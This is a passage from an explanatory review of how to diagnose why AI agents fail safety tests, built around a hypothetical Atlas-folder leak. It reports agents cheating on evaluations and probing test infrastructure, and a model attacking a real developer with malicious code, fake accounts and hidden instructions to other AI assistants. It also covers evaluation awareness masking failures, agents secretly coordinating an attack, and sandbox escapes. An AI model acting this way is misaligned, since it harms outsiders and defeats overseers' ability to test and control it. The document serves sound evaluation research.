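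The paper argues that anyone who claims an agent can combine what it has learned should provide diagnostic evidence as well as a success rate. It proposes a minimum diagnostic for each kind of claim and a reporting standard that existing benchmarks could adopt.

The bracket models in the previous section and the "fake grokked" models both support the premise. The bracket models all did well on familiar strings but followed different rules on unfamiliar ones.

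Testers don't always have to look inside the model. They could put lunch menus in the Atlas folder and patient records in a new one. An agent that applies the rule to a folder's contents will share the first folder and refuse to share the second. If it has only memorized the name "Atlas", it will do the opposite, and if it refuses all contractors, it will share neither. Two well-chosen tests can therefore distinguish between explanations that hundreds of similar tests can't, but only if the tester has thought of those explanations.

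With a complete list of a model's mechanisms, testers could check which mechanism had produced a refusal and calculate what share of all the mechanisms their tests had used. That share would be much closer to code coverage than a count of neurons or of RACC's 64 directions. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed at this kind of full understanding. But according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now concentrates more on research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

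According to Lindsey, fully explaining a model's mechanisms has proved difficult, but translating its internal activity into text is proving tractable. Anthropic already builds monitors on such tools, although the team doesn't consider them reliable enough to be the main line of defense. One reason for this change in approach is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better at this than earlier Claude models. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* describes a similar move away from full reverse-engineering by Google DeepMind's team a year earlier.

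The team's change of priorities is a reason not to plan safety tests around a full list of mechanisms, because the team had more experience with the problem than almost anyone and had full access to its own company's models. But one such change doesn't prove that a full list is impossible.

The translation tools could still supply some of the diagnostic evidence that the ICML paper calls for. In one study, Anthropic trained Claude to turn its internal activity into readable text. If an agent refused to share the Atlas folder, a tester could check whether the translation mentioned patient records. If it didn't, the tester would have less reason to trust the refusal and could try more combinations like that one. A translation can be wrong or incomplete, so the lack of a mention wouldn't prove that the agent had missed the connection. The tester also has to run a test before there is anything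 to translate, so the tools could help testers judge the tests they have run but would give only indirect hints about the ones they have left out.

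## Which agent failures have other causes, and how can they be told apart?

An agent might know that a rule forbids sharing the Atlas folder and share it anyway to finish the job. A tester who looked only for combinations the agent can't handle would have no reason to expect this.

*Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young, 2026) distinguishes a model's capabilities (what it would usually succeed at if it tried) from its propensities (what it tends to do). The chaining hypothesis attributes failures to a missing capability. The most serious objection to it is that some of the worst incidents so far involved highly capable agents that tended to misuse their capabilities.

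### Cheating

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines cheating as reaching a goal by a shortcut that is outside the task's scope or against its rules. Its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* covers cybersecurity tests in which an agent has to find a hidden string of characters in a simulated environment. Every model sometimes tried to cheat, though nobody had prompted it to. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that there were five models. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that weren't the target, and probed the test software for the answer.

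One task was impossible because AISI had set it up wrongly. The agent kept looking for a way around the problem and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation infrastructure. The attempt set off a security alert and did no damage, but AISI says it could have succeeded against less secure systems. Weak composition is an unlikely cause, since the agent had to combine several facts about its surroundings to find this route.

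AISI found no clear relationship between a model's capability and how often it cheated, and concluded that training methods matter a great deal. Its five models are too few to rule out a relationship, but a larger comparison also suggests that the models' shared design can't be the main cause. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests by an AI security company, reports how often 20 models cheated in 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) gives the range as 0.8% of runs for GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. A limit common to all transformers wouldn't produce a nearly 80-fold difference between them.

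Differences in ability might still explain some of that range, because several open-weight models were near the bottom. The cheating rates probably also count failures with different causes. In one of Gray Swan's scenarios, an agent asked to free up space deleted a large file that another team was using. The agent may have taken a shortcut, or it may have failed to connect the file with the team that needed it.

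Some cheating could also be a misunderstanding. When AISI asked models about their cheating, the models described it as wrong less than half the time. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested the effect of stating the rule in the prompt. Across 22 models and 23 cybersecurity tasks, the rate of cheating fell from 33.0% with no instruction to 8.5% with a strict one that listed forbidden methods and warned that cheaters would fail. Misunderstanding could account for much of the original cheating, but it's a poor explanation for the cheating that continued under the strict instruction. Cheating increased in four models, but this may be chance, because each model tried each task only once per prompt.

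An agent's recent experience can change its tendency to cheat without changing its abilities. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran experiments on more than 20,000 agents based on six leading models. Some agents saw a teammate's cheat that had been accepted, and others saw an empty record. When they all moved on to a new problem with an empty record, 70% of those that had seen the cheat cheated, compared with 32% of the others. What they had seen was the only planned difference between the groups, so this is strong evidence that seeing the cheat raised the rate.

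### An attack on a real developer

In July 2026, AISI discovered that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had acted against real people during a cybersecurity test. AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and its usual safeguards were off. It went beyond the test's scope in 9 of 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst run, it submitted malicious code to a real developer's software project, created fake accounts to press for approval, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with hidden instructions.

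Mythos 5 had described the people it was attacking as "personas" in the exercise, so it might have attacked only because it didn't know that the developer was real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, tested this by returning to the point just before the attack and editing the summary of the model's earlier work. They added as many as 16 pieces of information which implied or stated that the developer was a real person with no part in the test, then let the model continue with simulated tools. Separately, they asked it whether an attack would be in scope and whether it would harm anyone real.

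After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But it kept attacking in every observed run, even with all 16 edits. With a further section instructing it not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs.

The model could evidently combine the facts, because it reached the right conclusion when asked. The chaining hypothesis would not have predicted this failure. Five other models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5, also often attacked in situations where they said attacking would cause harm. For three of the six, however, the evidence of a gap between what they said and what they did was unclear when the question was only whether the developer was real.

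It's less certain that the models had the conclusion in mind while they worked. Depending on the model, only 11 to 57% of the runs with an attack contained any written reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion allowed it to carry on. For example, it inferred that the developer was an AI agent because the project contained an instruction file for an AI coding assistant, but a human developer who uses such an assistant would have that file too. They found many clearly invalid arguments that the developer was simulated and none that the developer was real, whereas random mistakes would probably have gone in both directions.

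The objection doesn't rule out every forecast based on generalization. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that Mythos 5's alignment training may carry over better to direct questions than to long, difficult tasks, though they couldn't test this without details of the training. If they're right, the model's tendency to attack is itself a failure of generalization, so "the model tends to do it" and "safe behavior didn't generalize" may sometimes describe the same failure.

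### When the model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it may be in a test, can hide a failure even when the testers have chosen the right combination. A test might include Atlas, the contractor and the rule, and the agent might refuse to share the folder because the situation looks staged. Testing more combinations won't reveal this failure, though it would if the testers had never tried Atlas.

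AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation (a test of whether it behaves as intended). This could hide failures from testers. Suppose an agent shares the Atlas folder in 20% of runs when it thinks the job is real, and never when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 96% of runs, testers will see it share the folder in only 0.8% of runs.

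That calculation assumes that suspicion changes behavior, which it may not. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) distinguishes evaluation awareness from evaluation invariance, which means that a model behaves the same whether or not it thinks it is being tested. An invariant model could suspect a test every time without making the results misleading. Anthropic's reviewers, using interpretability tools, judged that in 43% of audit transcripts Mythos 5.2 treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice. But cheema points out that Anthropic says little about how the behavior changed, or by how much.

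This uncertainty affects how researchers interpret good results. Järviniemi and colleagues also ran eight models through 100 simulated scenarios similar to the July incident. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, but three later Anthropic models did so in 1% or less. The later models were also much more likely to suspect that they were in an alignment evaluation, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs, so the researchers can't confidently say that the later models are better aligned. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or evaluation awareness explains the improvement.

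If a model suspects that its surroundings are simulated, the bias can run the other way, because the model may see no harm in an attack that it would avoid in real life. GPT-6 Astra tried to deliver malicious code in 32% of runs, but in 89% of runs it stated in its reasoning that the results from its tools were fabricated. The 32% may therefore overestimate how often it would do this outside a test, just as the later Anthropic models' rates may be too low.

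### A test prompt that causes the failure

A test can also produce failures that rarely happen elsewhere. Researchers took a prompt published in 2024 that pressures a model to commit insider trading and wrote 200 versions with the same meaning but different lengths. They ran each version 100 times on each of several models. Llama 3.3 helped with the insider trading in more than 85% of runs with the published prompt, but in only 1% of runs with shorter versions. Claude Sonnet 4 refused every version.

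The shorter versions show that Llama could apply the rule against insider trading. The researchers suspect that the published prompt had entered some models' training data, though they don't know why this would lead to violations. Length may also contribute, since Llama and Qwen 3 committed more violations with other versions about as long as the original than with short ones. A shorter version may also put less pressure on the model, even if its meaning is roughly the same.

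If familiarity with the prompt is the cause, the result is almost the reverse of what the transfer hypothesis predicts, because the wording most likely to be familiar led to the worst results. A single scenario can't show how common this is, but it gives testers a reason to reword any published test in several ways before drawing conclusions from it, and to keep some tests private.

### The case for testing behavior

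Agent failures have so many possible causes that testers should arguably spend less effort on explaining them and just measure what agents do. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young support this approach, arguing that researchers don't yet understand models' internals well enough to judge safety from them, so practically all useful assessments are behavioral. They also expect propensities to matter more as models improve, because fewer dangerous actions will be beyond a model's abilities.

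They object, however, to tests that describe a situation in a few sentences and ask the model what it would do. For example, a question might say that a folder holds patient records and ask whether to share it with a contractor. A working agent instead receives a stream of emails, chat messages and files, and may have to combine several of them to infer the important fact, which is already given in the question. An agent also has far more possible actions than a yes-or-no answer allows. They acknowledge that the evidence against such questionnaires is still preliminary, but the behavior of Mythos 5 is a striking example of what they warn about.

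Testing agents in realistic situations would avoid that problem, but it would still show only what they did in those situations. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young themselves point out that any general conclusion about a model's safety assumes that its behavior carries over to other situations. A tester with 2,000 pairs of a folder and a rule needs to know whether that assumption holds, and for many of the bracket models it did not.

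Measuring a model's internals doesn't yet fill this gap well either, since the interference score only weakly predicted individual mistakes. Behavioral tests remain the best evidence of whether an agent is safe enough to use, but testers can learn more from them by changing one possible cause at a time, as Järviniemi and colleagues did.

### Four tests for the Atlas failure

Suppose an agent has shared Atlas with the contractor. The procedure below is a proposed way to find out why. Researchers have run versions of its steps separately, and SEAM, the benchmark with the pregnant customer and the hot tub, came close to combining them. But SEAM's tasks were short and written for the benchmark, and the procedure has no track record on a company's own agent.

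The tester first checks that the agent can recall both facts when asked, and that no summary had removed the rule from its context. If the agent was supposed to learn what Atlas holds by opening it, the tester also checks that the agent opened it. If the tester finds nothing wrong, they replay the run many times from just before the agent shared the folder, first unchanged and then with one change at a time.

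| Step | Result | Likely meaning | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State that Atlas holds patient records | Sharing stops | The agent hadn't connected Atlas with its contents | The sentence acted as a general warning |
| | Sharing continues | This fact wasn't the missing piece | The agent didn't retrieve the rule, or it ignored it |
| Allow written reasoning | Sharing stops | The agent could make the link only by writing it down | Reasoning made it more cautious or more suspicious of a test |
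| | Sharing continues | If the reasoning names the conflict, the agent went ahead despite it | If not, the agent may have missed the conflict or not written it down |
| Shorten the context | Sharing stops | Something about the history caused the failure | The cause could be its length or its content |
| | Sharing continues | A long history isn't necessary for the failure | A different cause may operate in short contexts |
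| Ask whether sharing is permitted | The agent says no | It can make the connection | It may not have done so while working |
| | The agent says yes | It can't make the connection | It may be justifying what it was about to do |

**Stating the linking fact.** To check whether this fact works only as a general warning, the tester can instead add a sentence that mentions patient records without linking them to Atlas, such as "Some company folders hold patient records". If that stops the agent too, the missing link probably wasn't the problem. If the agent shares the folder even after reading that Atlas holds patient records, the tester can state that sharing it would break the rule, which leaves the agent nothing to combine. The difference between giving information and giving an explicit instruction can be large, since 16 pieces of information about the developer never stopped Mythos 5, but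 an explicit instruction usually did.

**Allowing written reasoning.** This step is most informative for a model with weak latent reasoning, because a model that can already link the facts silently has less need to write them down. What the model writes can help identify the cause of a failure, but if it doesn't mention a cause, that is only weak evidence against it. AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it in their reasoning, and sometimes considered whether an action would be cheating and then took it.

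The tester can **shorten the context** but should keep the rule, the request and whatever the agent has learned about Atlas. If the agent stops sharing the folder, the tester can replace the removed history with ordinary work of the same length. If the agent then shares the folder again, length is a likely cause. If it doesn't, the original history may have contained a bad example, like the cheats in Vaid's experiments. Shortening the context can also make the failure more likely, because some agents behave more safely after a series of ordinary tasks.

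A tester who asks the agent directly should do so in a separate copy of the run, so that the question can't influence the action. The differing answers about harm and about whether the developer was real show that the wording needs care. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young's criticism applies here too, because an answer of "no" is evidence that the agent can make the connection, but not that it will act on it.

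The clearest sign of a chaining failure would be that the agent stops sharing Atlas when it reads the linking fact or writes out its reasoning, but not when it reads the general warning. If asked to answer without writing out its reasoning, it would say that sharing is permitted. An agent that tends to put the job first would say that sharing is forbidden and then share the folder in every version. Real results will probably be less clear, because one agent can have both problems.

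They will also be noisy. If an agent shares Atlas in one run out of ten, 25 replays will contain no failures about 7% of the time by chance. The tester would need well over 25 replays of each version to measure anything but a large change.

Evaluation awareness can affect every step, since a replay is itself a test and an added sentence about patient records may look planted. The tester can search the agent's reasoning for signs that it suspected a test, and ask it afterward what it thinks the run was for. Järviniemi and colleagues did both in their 100 scenarios. They left GPT-6 Astra out of their replays of the July incident because it so often believed the situation was simulated. The procedure may therefore be least reliable for the most capable models.

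### What better composition makes possible

An agent that reliably connects Atlas with the rule won't leak the folder by accident. But suppose the contractor needs the files today, the user is insistent, and the software blocks direct sharing. An agent that is good at combining facts might notice that the backup tool can copy any folder, that the contractor can open the backup drive, and that nobody reviews backups. An agent that is worse at combining facts would be more likely to give up.

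Results from the 100 simulated attack scenarios fit this concern. The share of runs in which the model tried to deliver malicious code rose from 8% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 60% for the more capable Mythos 5. Among OpenAI's models, it rose from 0% for GPT-5.5 to 7% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 32% for GPT-6 Astra. When Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stopped short of an attack, the main reason was practical obstacles they met or expected. Their low rates therefore partly reflect limited ability, and might have been higher if the attack had been easier.

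Ability alone doesn't determine whether a model attacks, because the later Anthropic models hardly ever did. Evaluation awareness makes their scores hard to interpret, but the models were at least able to refrain. When Claude Opus 5, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 stopped, they mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or out of scope.

The most elaborate incident of 2026 also depended on agents' skill at combining what they had learned. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how OpenAI agents that were supposed to be isolated found a way to exchange messages, then coordinated an attack lasting several days on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By sharing their findings, they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, which made them much more dangerous than agents that couldn't build on one another's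 work.

The same trend appears when researchers tell models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an environment that restricts what they can do. 凤凰网 reports that a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off escaped the weakest sandbox unnoticed in 45% of the attempts it made, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. The monitor had access only to the model's actions, not its reasoning. Mythos 5.2 refused to try in 64% of all runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of them. The 45% measures the model's ability to escape, while the 64% is closer to a measure of its willingness, and a change in either would change the risk.

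A company whose new agent has stopped leaking Atlas by accident should therefore test it again with an obstacle. The tester could block the sharing tool, have the user insist on a deadline, and leave a poorly guarded backup drive where the agent can access it. If the agent reports that it can't complete the job, the improvement in composition has made it safer in this case. If it uses the drive, the accidental leaks are gone, but the agent now fails in a way that the company's old tests didn't check for.
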